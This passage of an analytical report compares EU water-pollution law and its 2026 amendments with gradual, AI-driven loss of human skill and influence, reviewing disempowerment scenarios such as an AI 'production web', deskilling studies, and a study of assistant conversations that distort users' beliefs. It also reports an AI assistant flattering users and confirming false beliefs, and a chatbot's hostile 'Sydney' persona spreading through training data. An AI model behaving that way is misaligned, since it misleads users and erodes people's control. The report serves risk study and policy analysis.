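Slow natural recovery can justify going beyond the last column. For the new entries, governments must start monitoring by December 2027 and have a preliminary programme of measures by December 2030. The European Environmental Bureau's *EU Council adopts improved water quality standards* calls the timelines "excessive". They are shorter than those in the original directive, which allowed up to 27 years, compared with 19 here. However, many governments have already treated extensions as part of the timetable.

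### More data, fewer reports on action

The amendments strengthen several parts of the cycle of reporting and revision. Governments must now publish their chemical monitoring data every two years and their data on plants and animals every three, so the public no longer has to wait for the six-yearly plan. The European Environment Agency will process the figures so that people can compare countries. The Commission can set common indicators of progress, which would show improvements in individual elements while the one-out-all-out rule continues to decide the overall status. Each new plan must also summarise what the government did about the Commission's suggestions for improving the last one. This gives the Commission's review a little more weight, because a government that ignored the suggestions will have no action to report.

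At the same time, the Parliament and the Council abolished the interim reports that governments wrote three years after each plan to describe their progress with the measures. They say these reports "did not prove effective", and fewer reports leave officials more time for other work. But the Commission had just found that many promised measures never happened. If the invented lake's government promises in its plan of December 2027 to plant strips beside every stream and plants none, it would have had to address this in an interim report by 2030. The failure will now come up in the next plan, in 2033. Meanwhile, the public will receive frequent data showing that the lake is still green, but less information about why.

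Future changes to the lists of pollutants will also need full legislation, agreed by both the Parliament and the Council. The Commission had wanted a more streamlined procedure, but the other two institutions restored the articles that reserve the decision for them. The Commission must review the lists every six years, starting by May 2032. If its next proposal takes as long as this one, a substance it identifies in 2032 will get a legal limit in about 2036, and if the compliance period is also as long, waters will not have to meet that limit until about 2049. There is a reasonable case for elected politicians deciding these limits, which can cost water companies, manufacturers and farmers a great deal, but it makes revising the standards slower than the monitoring meant to inform them.

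Courts get a larger role. Environmental organisations that meet national requirements must be able to challenge decisions, acts and omissions under the articles on objectives, programmes of measures and management plans. This addresses the gap that the Weser ruling left, because campaigners beside a lake may have no farm permit to contest but could now argue that the programme for the whole lake is too weak, or that the government has failed to adopt one that could work. National law already allowed such cases in some places, and each government may still decide at what stage a challenge is possible. The right is also useful only if judges are willing to examine the missing calculation. Still, it is probably the change that does most to address pollution from many small sources.

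### Two new exemptions

The 2026 directive adds the Court's definition of deterioration to the law and creates two exceptions to it. The Parliament and the Council explain that court judgments, longer lists and stricter limits had together made the rule harder to apply, particularly for building projects.

One exception allows a project to harm a water body if officials can no longer detect the effect after one year, or after three at most for plants and animals. The damage must not come from discharging a pollutant, an authority must assess it in advance, and somebody must check afterwards that it has gone. A bridge builder who stirs up a river bed for one summer could use this exception.

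The other covers moving polluted water or sediment without adding to the total pollution. For example, a contractor may need to pump contaminated water out of a building pit. The receiving water must already be failing for most of the pollutants concerned, and its ecological status must not drop a class. Drinking water must not need more treatment, and the contractor must have no significantly better option.

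These conditions are fairly strict, and both exceptions deal with a real problem, since a law that stops every temporary disturbance would also stop some river restoration. But both apply to one project at a time. Suppose a new project disturbs the same stretch of river every year, and each one passes because its own effect fades within twelve months. The river would be recovering from one project whenever the next began. None of the conditions for short-lived damage requires the authority to add up the effects of successive projects. A careful official might do so anyway, and the general duty to protect other waters in the district still applies. But environmental assessors have the same weakness with small permits, and the EU has now built it into an exemption.

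### The mining dispute

In December 2025, three months before the amendments became law, the Commission announced another revision of the directive as part of RESourceEU, its action plan for securing critical raw materials. These are metals and minerals that Europe needs for batteries, electronics and weapons but largely imports. In its overview of the directive, the Commission describes a "targeted revision" meant to remove regulatory bottlenecks while keeping high standards for health and the environment.

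Commission sources told El Periódico (*Europa permitirá más vertidos en ríos para facilitar la extracción de minerales*, 2026) that they were considering changes to the directive only because Europe was short of materials such as lithium, cobalt, copper and tungsten. They pointed to recent export restrictions by China, the main supplier. The Commission had identified 47 strategic projects, seven of them in Spain, and mining companies said the directive was keeping them from getting permits. The sources described "surgical" changes that would allow more pollution from projects of overriding interest.

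The companies want Article 4(7), or something like it, extended to chemical pollution because of how the directive's rules combine. Suppose a planned mine pumps out groundwater to keep its pit dry and releases water containing nickel into a river. Article 4(7) can excuse the lower groundwater level if the mine is important enough and the company meets the other conditions. It can't excuse the nickel, because it covers pollution only where the water falls from high to good status. If the river already exceeds the nickel limit, any measurable increase counts as deterioration, so the authority has to refuse. The 2026 exemptions don't help, since one excludes discharges of pollutants and the other requires that the total load does not rise. So a government could approve a dam that wipes out a river's salmon, on grounds of public interest, but not a lithium mine that adds slightly to a pollutant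 already over its limit.

The opposing argument is that a discharge differs from a dam because a company can usually treat its water before releasing it, though at a cost, whereas nobody can build a dam that leaves the river as it was. Metals also travel downstream into other people's water, and some stay in the sediment for a very long time. If a government could exempt any polluter whose product it considered strategic, other industries would ask for the same treatment. The European Environmental Bureau's *Commission water law roundtable in Stockholm risks becoming a mining industry get-together* (2026) also argues that a weaker law would punish companies that had already invested in treatment. It says Europe forgoes about €51.1 billion in benefits each year by not reaching good status for its surface waters.

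The argument about procedure was just as bitter. In February the European Environmental Bureau complained that mining and steel companies dominated the guest list for a roundtable in Stockholm under the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall. In April, in *Alarm at closed-door talks on EU water protections with Swedish mining industry* (2026), it objected to a private meeting there to which no environmental group was invited. The Commission held a four-week public call for evidence from 17 March 2026, asking people to describe the bottlenecks it had already cited in December 2025 as a reason for the revision.

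In May the Commission published guidance on applying the existing law to mining and metal processing. The Brussels Times' *New EU water guidance targets mining, environmental goals* reports that the document is not binding and gives examples of how authorities could use existing flexibilities, including the two new exemptions, for raw materials projects. Environmental groups read the guidance as proof that no revision was needed. It is awkward for the Commission to explain how to permit mines under a law it is proposing to change for blocking them. But guidance can only help where the law leaves room for interpretation, and the law leaves very little in the nickel example.

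On 8 September five organisations, including the European Environmental Bureau (EEB) and WWF's European office, complained to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions but cannot stop a legislative proposal. BNN Bloomberg's *EU faces complaint over plan to simplify more environmental laws* (2026) reports their main charge, that the Commission was pressing ahead without enough evidence. In the EEB's *Commission skipped due process in revising water law* (2026), the groups say that the Commission committed itself before it had assessed or consulted on anything, and then told the public that its impact assessment would examine only ways of revising the law. They also report that LKAB and Boliden, two Swedish companies whose projects had served as examples of the problem, have since received permits.

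Those permits weaken the claim that the directive makes mining impossible. They do not show how long the companies waited, what the conditions cost or whether other projects were abandoned earlier, all of which an impact assessment should determine. Neither side has established how many mines the directive has stopped. In September 2026 the dispute was still about the Commission's intentions, because its overview of the directive listed the announcement and the consultation but no proposed text.

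### Signed statements

While the Commission was considering how to loosen the law, it was also pressing governments to comply with it. Its review of the third plans included recommendations for each country, which it meant to use in a "structured dialogue" with the governments. Some of these talks produced signed statements. In October 2026 Roswall and Belgium's regional ministers agreed on shared priorities for reaching good status (European Commission, *Commission & Belgium commit to stronger EU water laws implementation*, 2026), and the Dutch declaration followed in December. Both countries have districts where more than 90% of surface waters fall short of good ecological status, according to the Environment Agency.

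The statements deal with one country's problems at a time, which the working groups of the Common Implementation Strategy were not set up to do. The 2027 deadline also gives them some force, because after it governments lose the easiest reasons for delay and the Commission will find it easier to take them to court. This is closer to a penalty default than anything in the directive's first 25 years, because a government that cooperates now may hope to avoid a case it would probably lose.

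The threat is weaker than it looks, though, because the Commission would have to sue most member states at once and has limited staff for lawsuits. Governments can also lower their objectives under Article 4(5), which does not expire, and those that expect the law to change have less reason to make expensive promises under the current version. Statements signed between October and December 2026 are too recent to have affected water, so their value depends on whether the measures appear in the fourth plans, whose drafts were due that December.

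### Did the revisions use what the directive had taught?

The 2026 amendments came about roughly as Sabel and Zeitlin expected of a self-revising law, though it took seven years to get from evaluation to legislation. The fitness check had identified chemical pollution and infrequent reporting as weaknesses, and the new law deals with both. Several of the new limits came from years of government monitoring for PFAS and medicines. Experts from the member states and interest groups took part in the reviews of the lists, and the Parliament and the Council asked that the Common Implementation Strategy's working groups stay closely involved. The definition of deterioration came from 11 years of experience with the Weser ruling.

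Critics of the raw materials revision have the stronger argument about procedure. The fitness check attributed the directive's failures to slow implementation, lack of money and conflicting policies, and the review of February 2025 repeated those points. Neither identified permits for mines as a main reason, which is unsurprising because both were meant to explain why Europe's waters were not recovering, not to assess whether the law was delaying industry. In the preamble to the 2026 amendments, the Parliament and the Council acknowledge that mining for the green transition may conflict with the directive, and propose that the Commission identify such conflicts in its regular report on the directive's implementation. The Commission had announced its revision before that text was adopted.

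Supporters of the revision can reply that a law's own reviews tend to cover the questions its officials already care about. The fitness check came out before China restricted its exports, and water experts were unlikely to bring up lithium supply. Mining companies know from their own applications how the permit rules work, and bringing in newcomers with knowledge the original participants lacked is part of experimentalist theory itself. On this view, the raw materials plan supplied information that the directive's reporting cycle was not designed to collect. This is a fair defence of reopening the question, but it is weaker as a defence of announcing the answer three months before asking for evidence.

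Neither revision takes up diffuse pollution, the problem the directive's own process had documented most thoroughly. The network's pilot basins reported it from farms in 2005, the fitness check named it in 2019, and the Commission's review found it in almost every river basin district in 2025. The 2026 amendments tell governments to put controls at the source first "where possible", but still do not require them to work out how much phosphorus a lake can take or to divide that amount among the farms around it.

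## 2019 to 2026: is AI-driven erosion like diffuse pollution?

An official who examines one farm at a time will miss the combined effect of 500 farms on a lake. In February 2019 two political scientists described a similar blind spot in how governments thought about AI.

### Harm without a culprit

In 2019, most analysts divided the risks of AI into misuse, such as a criminal faking a video, and accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. In both cases, one person or machine could have prevented the harm by behaving differently. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) added structural risk, where the danger stays about the same even if any one agent changes its behaviour. They compare it to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

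Their main example from AI fits the idea only partly. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive. The pressure was structural, but one engineer who left the brake on would have prevented that death, whereas no single farmer could have saved the lake.

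In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha distinguishes individual and collective harm from societal harm, which she argues cannot be reduced to the other two and which policymakers often overlook. Drawing on environmental law, she proposes mandatory impact assessments with public feedback, independent monitoring of AI's effects on society, and rights to information, participation and access to the courts that do not depend on showing individual harm. Such access to the courts resembles the right to challenge a weak programme of measures, which the EU added to its water law in 2026.

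*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. One of its six types is "diffusion of responsibility", where nobody in particular is responsible for creating or deploying the technology. Its real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by more than $1 trillion within minutes. People reversed the damage.

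Their other examples are fictional. In one, competing companies automate their management because the software makes better decisions, and firms that keep people in charge cannot match their prices. The automated companies trade mostly with each other. Eventually they form a "production web" that no longer needs human workers or customers and uses up farmland and drinking water. Critch and Russell compare the web to an algal bloom, which grows on sunlight and whatever the sea contains and sometimes poisons swimmers as a side effect. They also mention lead in food, which can slowly damage people's mental health although nobody notices it in any one meal.

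Around the same time, Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) questioned the common assumption that an existential catastrophe has to be a single decisive event. She proposes an "accumulative" path, in which smaller harms, usually discussed as ethical or social problems, add up until they pass a critical threshold. In her scenario, manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights together weaken society until a shock it would otherwise have survived causes it to collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of risk as unintentional, with many agents and non-linear effects, and concludes that much of the management would have to happen "downstream", for example by making sure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs. For water pollution, the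 equivalent would be treating the lake rather than reducing runoff from farms.

### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

The fullest version of the argument appeared in January 2025. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set it out in six steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. People depend on large systems such as economies, states and cultures, which at present give them approximately what they want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
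2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human work and thought to function.
3. If AI takes over much of that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
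5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually be unable to feed themselves.

The second step carries most of the weight. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and the share of GDP that pays for labour has stayed near 60% for more than a century. Companies therefore make what people want largely because people earn wages and spend them. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar case for culture and the state:

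| System | Why it has needed people | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers earn the money that they spend as consumers | Income goes to whoever controls the AI systems, which also decide on hiring and investment |
| Culture | Ideas spread through people, so ideas that ruined their followers tended to die out | AI systems can write, select and spread ideas without human followers |
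| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials, and soldiers who may refuse an order | AI companies supply the tax revenue, and AI systems do much of the administration and policing |

The paper's evidence for the last row is the example of "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention because they depend on them less. This is evidence that dependence matters, but oil states also differ from other states in many ways unrelated to taxation.

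Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, through shares or state payments, but have less and less say in what the economy produces or what the government does. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Relative disempowerment is milder but harder to notice, because GDP would be growing and public services might be excellent.

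They expect people to have trouble stopping the process because each safeguard depends on another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This replaces lost wages, but citizens who used to fund the government now depend on it for their living, so they have less leverage if it stops listening to them. Competition also makes the process harder to stop, since a company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that does not. In this account, the outcome can happen without anyone wanting it or AI systems planning it.

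"Gradual Disempowerment" recommends measuring human influence, restricting what AI systems may decide or own, and strengthening democratic processes. It says the restrictions will probably work mostly as stopgaps, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process as a whole.

The whole argument depends on AI becoming a better and cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role. If people remained necessary for a substantial part of the economy, they would keep some of the leverage described in the second step. The paper gives no probability or date for this change and does not measure how far it has gone.

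### Who would lose power?

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, wrote one of the most detailed criticisms, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. He accepts that wages may disappear but points out that people would still own the capital. AI systems could invest it for them, and governments could tax whatever the AI systems themselves earned. People with money would also keep deciding which films and news to pay for, so culture would have to please them. He thinks this leads to an extreme concentration of power among a few people rather than the disempowerment of everyone.

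Davidson also doubts that those few would give up power. Only a handful of companies and countries lead in AI, and the dozens of people who run them would have a strong interest in staying in control. If their AI systems were truthful, these people would learn of the danger in time. He guesses that a world where everyone loses power, even though engineers have made AI do what its developers intend, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals.

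Defenders of the argument reply that formal ownership is not the same as control. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has very little say in how it is spent. Sceptics answer that English kings lost their power through civil war, a royal execution and the threat of more, so the process was neither gradual nor unnoticed. Both points seem right to me. Together they suggest that people can keep formal power after losing real control, but that they usually notice and fight back.

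The defenders have a better answer on culture. People's tastes come largely from the culture around them, so whoever produces most of the culture influences what consumers will want to pay for. Davidson replies that people will own the AI systems that produce culture. But a company that owns such a system may want clicks, as many companies already do.

Kulveit (2025), in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, complains that critics keep moving the problem elsewhere. When he says people may lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute. When he says the state may stop listening, they rely on culture and democracy, and when he raises culture, they return to economics or government. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all three systems would be losing their need for people at the same time. He is equally sceptical of leaving the problem to future AI systems,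 because powerful companies and governments will probably have built them and decided whose interests they serve. He also speculates that people avoid the subject for reasons such as career incentives at AI companies, but this has no bearing on whether the argument is correct.

Much of this dispute has little bearing on the comparison with water. Davidson finds the argument much more convincing as an account of how *most* people could lose influence while a small elite keeps it, without anyone deliberately seizing power. That would still be AI-driven erosion, and a law to prevent it would face nearly the same difficulty whether or not a few dozen people kept their power.

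Davidson's more important suggestion is that, because the process is gradual, people will understand it better as it unfolds and can respond then, with help from powerful AI. The European water record is a reason for caution. Officials were already reporting farm pollution as a main obstacle in 2005, yet the EU's 2026 amendments still left the remedy largely to each government. People can understand a slow problem for 20 years and still be unwilling to pay to solve it. Davidson could fairly reply that a threat to everyone's power would motivate governments far more than farm pollution does.

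### Resistance and uneven change

The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), arguing that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes matters worse. He finds it implausible that society would slide towards catastrophe without much opposition, as it does in their scenarios, because new technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on AI, among other demands. Workers whose jobs AI threatens are also often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise.

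He also expects countries to diverge. The EU has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government controls both companies and public debate more tightly. Countries are therefore more likely to follow different paths, some of which might reverse, than to share one permanent loss of influence.

I think this objection makes a good case that people would react, but a weaker case that their reaction would work. Jedlička himself notes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but think an AI-equipped police force could prevent it. Jedlička also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the technology and who defend its expansion. Europe's livestock farmers have played a similar role in water policy.

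### What researchers have measured

Most of this literature is theoretical, but by early 2026 a few studies had measured people losing skills or letting AI make judgements for them.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It compared only examinations that doctors performed without the system, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a fall of about 60 patients per 1,000 examined. The doctors were experienced, so beginners failing to learn does not explain the fall. However, the study compared two periods and did not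 assign doctors at random, so other changes at the centres could explain some of it.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment, which is better evidence of cause. In it, 52 software developers, mostly junior, completed tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and only half had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the developers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The group with the assistant finished the tasks slightly faster, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. How developers used the assistant seemed to matter, since those who asked it to explain concepts did better than those who had it write the code. The experiment was small and tested learning over a very short time, so it cannot show whether the gap lasts.

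Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated classifier to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Examples include the assistant confirming a false belief or writing a personal message that the user sends unchanged. The potential for distortion was severe for beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, for value judgements in one in 2,100, and for actions in one in 6,000. The risk per conversation is small, but a hypothetical service with ten million conversations a day would have about 7,700 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. Users also tended to rate conversations with greater potential for distortion favourably.

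These figures describe potential harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. Anthropic was also studying its own product, but two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment* and had little reason to play down the problem.

None of these studies measures human influence over an economy, a culture or a state. Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to do so, such as tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, the share of popular content that people create, and the complexity of legislation. They also acknowledge that there is often no outside reference point for judging how well a system serves people, whereas officials classifying a lake can look for a similar lake that people have barely disturbed.

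### Six conditions compared

Nobody appears to have published a condition-by-condition comparison of AI-driven erosion with the diffuse pollution that the Water Framework Directive addresses. Smuha borrows from environmental law more generally, and Critch and Russell use the algal bloom only as an analogy. The comparison below is therefore this report's own.

AI-driven erosion closely resembles diffuse pollution in having many small contributors. Millions of people use AI assistants, and many employers decide separately which tasks to give them. The Claude study directly supports the comparison, because the worrying conversations were rare and scattered among ordinary ones. However, there is no estimate of how much each kind of user contributes, whereas the figures for Lough Neagh, though disputed, divide the phosphorus between farms, sewage works and septic tanks.

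Some AI-driven erosion, but not all of it, causes harm that appears only in the total. The Polish researchers found a loss of skill by looking at four centres, but a hospital manager could check for it in one. That loss is more like an occupational hazard than a polluted lake, because it appears wherever the system is in use and does not depend on what other hospitals do.

An invented example shows how a loss of skill could accumulate. Suppose 500 hospitals employ 1,500 doctors who can read scans without AI, and each hospital trains one new doctor every ten years. The 50 doctors trained each year replace the 50 who retire. AI then takes over the simple scans that trainees used to practise on, and hospitals stop training. Each hospital that skips its turn saves money and reduces the national total by one, which no patient would notice. After ten years without training, the country has 1,000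 such doctors left. Whether that is enough depends on how many it needs to check the AI systems, cover failures and teach the next generation, and no hospital has any reason to work that out.

The best measurements therefore cover the part of the problem least like diffuse pollution. There is almost no direct evidence yet for the proposed harms that resemble it most, such as a state losing interest in citizens whose taxes it no longer needs.

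**Delay.** Nitrate can take decades to pass through groundwater, but the evidence so far suggests that AI affects individual skills quickly. The Polish doctors' results fell within three months, and the developers' quiz scores differed on the same day. Longer delays are plausible for institutions. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and students stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to replace it. The shortage would then appear years later, when the older experts retire, as in the hospital example. None of the three studies followed people for long enough to test this prediction.

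**Delayed recovery.** Phosphorus stored in the mud can keep a lake green after farmers have changed their practices. The missing generation of doctors would delay recovery in a similar way. If the 500 hospitals resumed training at the old rate after ten years, the 50 new doctors each year would only replace the 50 who retire, so the total would stay at 1,000 for another 20 years. It would then start to rise, because the doctors who were never trained would have been the next to retire, and it would return to 1,500 in year 40. The hospitals could shorten this delay by training twice as many people, if enough teachers remained, whereas a government has few cheap ways to remove phosphorus from a lake bed.

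Another possible store is the text companies use to train AI systems. In early 2023 Microsoft's chatbot sometimes adopted an emotional and hostile personality that called itself Sydney. People posted the conversations online, where they became part of the data for later systems. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could make an unrelated Meta model behave the same way. They consider the harm small. The episode shows that one system's output can resurface in another, but not that anyone lost influence as a result.

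A farmer who loses 30 kg of phosphorus keeps the extra grass, while swimmers downstream get the algae. AI-driven erosion can harm other people or the users themselves. When a doctor loses practice, patients bear most of the harm, and workers may bear it when an employer replaces them. But the developers who learned less harmed mainly themselves, as did anyone who let an assistant make a personal decision for them. Harm to users may weaken one of the usual arguments for regulation, since governments are generally more reluctant to protect adults from their own choices. Users who notice the loss also have a reason to change their habits without any law, but the Claude users' favourable ratings suggest that many do not notice it at the time. The European Commission has at least a rough estimate of the damage from farm nitrogen, but none of these studies estimates the damage from AI-driven erosion.

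**Reversibility.** Kulveit and colleagues call the final loss of influence "effectively irreversible", because people who have lost economic and political power no longer have the means to take it back. This claim follows from their argument but has the least evidence of any step in it. The flash crash was reversible, and a skilled doctor could probably recover with practice, though the Polish study did not test this. Rivers such as the Emscher have recovered from severe pollution, while deep groundwater may take longer than a human lifetime. For both problems, a claim that harm is reversible should state how long recovery would take. Jedlička adds that early decisions about a technology can be hard to undo because other people build on them. An 1846 law settled which railway gauge Britain would use, and later choices had to fit it.

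### Could governments act at the source?

The strongest objection to the comparison is that there are millions of farms but only a few leading AI companies. Jedlička lists a handful of corporations that dominate AI research in the United States, and Davidson relies on their small number when he argues that leaders could coordinate. A company that changes how its assistant behaves changes millions of conversations at once, and no farm adviser has that reach. Phosphate-free detergents are a similar case in water policy, because they helped to clean up European rivers without household inspections. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which governments phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

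The comparison with pollution works well for some of the problem. An assistant that flatters users or confirms their delusions is a bit like a detergent containing phosphate, because the company could probably remove the harmful part and still sell a useful product. Users might even prefer the changed assistant in the long run, although favourable ratings give companies a commercial reason to keep the harmful behaviour.

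A ban at source works much less well when the harm comes from what makes the product useful. Fertiliser also comes from far fewer factories than there are fields, but governments cannot make it safe there, because the nitrogen that feeds the crop is the same nitrogen that pollutes the water. The harm depends on how much farmers use and where. Likewise, an employer replaces staff with AI because the system does the job well, and no change to the system would prevent this without making it worse at the job. The AI company could still limit who may use the system and for what, just as governments limit spreading, but that is no longer a ban at source.

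The number of suppliers could also grow. Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek have released "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and a regulator can't easily recall the copies. The scenario in which Davidson finds gradual disempowerment most plausible has about 20 leading AI companies, with hundreds of others adapting their models for particular customers. Some customers want assistants that don't dwell on long-term risks, and some company will sell them one. Having few suppliers helps regulators today, but they can't count on that lasting.

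### Benefits, and institutions that respond

People choose AI because it helps them, just as farmers choose fertiliser. A more important difference from diffuse pollution is that AI may increase the influence people fear it will erode. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer might use an assistant to understand and contest an eviction notice, and so have more influence than before. Davidson goes further and argues that handing decisions to well-designed AI could give people more effective control over what happens to them, because human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent. Extra phosphorus does nothing comparable for a lake that already has too much. A good condition for society therefore can't be defined simply as the one with the least AI. Kulveit and colleagues list the distinction between AI that extends people's abilities and AI that displaces their influence as an open research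 question.

Finally, companies that use AI can change their behaviour to fit a rule. Nitrate behaves the same way whatever the law says, so officials can predict roughly what a given cut will do, even if they have to wait for the effect. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that rules for "high-risk" AI systems will lead companies to split up or relabel their products to fall below the threshold, which moves the harm without removing it. His working paper reasons from the general study of complex systems and does not give cases where this has happened. The difference from water pollution is also only partial, because farmers and governments react to rules too. Poland redrew its water bodies between plans, and livestock farmers won permission to use processed manure above the old limit.

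Unlike lakes, people can react, which is an advantage when it lets them correct a mistake. Unions can bargain over AI, schools can go back to written examinations, and hospitals can require doctors to examine some patients unaided. But people need judgement and influence to react, and AI-driven erosion would reduce both. Polluted water does not make the officials who sample it worse at their jobs, but a ministry that relies on AI to summarise letters from citizens may also use it to summarise their complaints about this, and by then its staff may be out of practice at reading the letters themselves. None of the three studies tested officials, so nobody knows whether this is happening in any government.

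## Could the directive's instruments be used for AI? A worked test

This section uses the 500 invented hospitals to test whether the directive's instruments would work on AI-driven erosion. The hospitals employ 1,500 doctors who can read scans without AI, and 50 of them retire each year. Suppose the government wants to keep enough of this ability to cope when the AI system fails or makes a mistake that only a person would catch. All the numbers about the hospitals are invented, but the studies of doctors are real.

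### What has happened to doctors' skills so far

Many doctors share the government's concern. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77% of US physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The best-known evidence is still the fall in unaided detection at four Polish colonoscopy centres. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence and lists seasonal variation and a change in the patients among the possible explanations for the fall.

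A Norwegian trial has since pointed the other way. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three clinics through about 5,000 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. Working unaided, the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before they had AI and 30.0% after they stopped using it.

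The two results are compatible. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations during a period when they were using AI on other patients, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian doctors had used AI for only about 130 examinations each on average, so the trial can't show what ten years of use would do. Neither study covers the main loss in the invented hospitals, which comes from no longer training new doctors.

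### A reference condition for doctors

For scan reading, the equivalent of a barely disturbed lake is a doctor who has never worked with AI, and such doctors still exist. Of the 22 accredited UK mammogram readers in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, only one had used AI before. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, consultant radiologists working without AI caught 68.5% of the cancers. A government could use a figure like this as its reference. If its own consultants later caught 60%, their ratio would be 60/68.5 = 0.88.

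The government would have to collect this baseline soon, because the number of doctors who have never used AI is shrinking. Officials can reconstruct a lake's past from the remains in its mud, but doctors' unaided skill leaves no record unless somebody tests it.

Scans have one advantage over lakes and colonoscopies. A hospital can keep a set of old scans with known answers and ask each generation of doctors to read it without harming any patient. Every colonoscopy test without AI involves a real patient. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with AI and 31.9% before they had it. At those rates, 1,000 examinations by such doctors without AI could leave about 76 more patients with an undetected polyp.

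A second difficulty is that an undisturbed lake is a reasonable goal, while having doctors work without AI may not be. In Singapore, the consultants caught 70.5% of cancers with AI, a small gain that could be due to chance, and the junior doctors improved more. The unaided ratio therefore measures how much skill the country has in reserve rather than the quality of its care, and the government needs to track both.

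*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes a similar distinction in mathematical form. Its disempowerment index is what a person could have achieved alone minus what they can expect to achieve by acting on an AI's advice. A rough calculation for the Singapore consultants gives 68.5 − 70.5 = −2, so they gained. The paper separately tracks what people could still secure through their own choices, which can shrink even while the advice is good. The paper is theoretical, and nobody appears to have calculated its index for a real profession.

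A reference is much harder to find for human influence in general. AI has affected, or will affect, every country's economy and government. Using a past year as the reference would build that year's inequalities into the standard, including who could afford a lawyer or get a minister's attention.

### Who may decide what counts as good

The European Parliament and the Council decided that good status should be the goal for every lake, and experts then worked out the numbers. No legislature has made the equivalent decision about skills, and the people who know most about them disagree. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner 2026), Eric Poon of Duke Health asks which skills doctors need to retain. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open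 an abdomen when something went wrong. Some 15 or 20 years later, he says they no longer need to.

If Chehade is right, a government that had made open surgery its reference would have spent two decades protecting a skill that was becoming less useful. But things worked out in his example because surgical technology improved enough to deal with its own complications, and nobody could be sure it would when the younger surgeons were training.

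A boundary is easier to justify if it follows from a definite need. Suppose the 500 hospitals produce 60,000 scans a day and a doctor working unaided can read 50. Reading them all without AI would take 1,200 doctors, or 0.80 of the original 1,500, so the boundary between good and moderate would be 0.80. But if ministers decide that only half the scans are urgent, 600 doctors are enough and the boundary falls to 0.40. The boundary therefore depends almost entirely on a political choice about which failure to prepare for.

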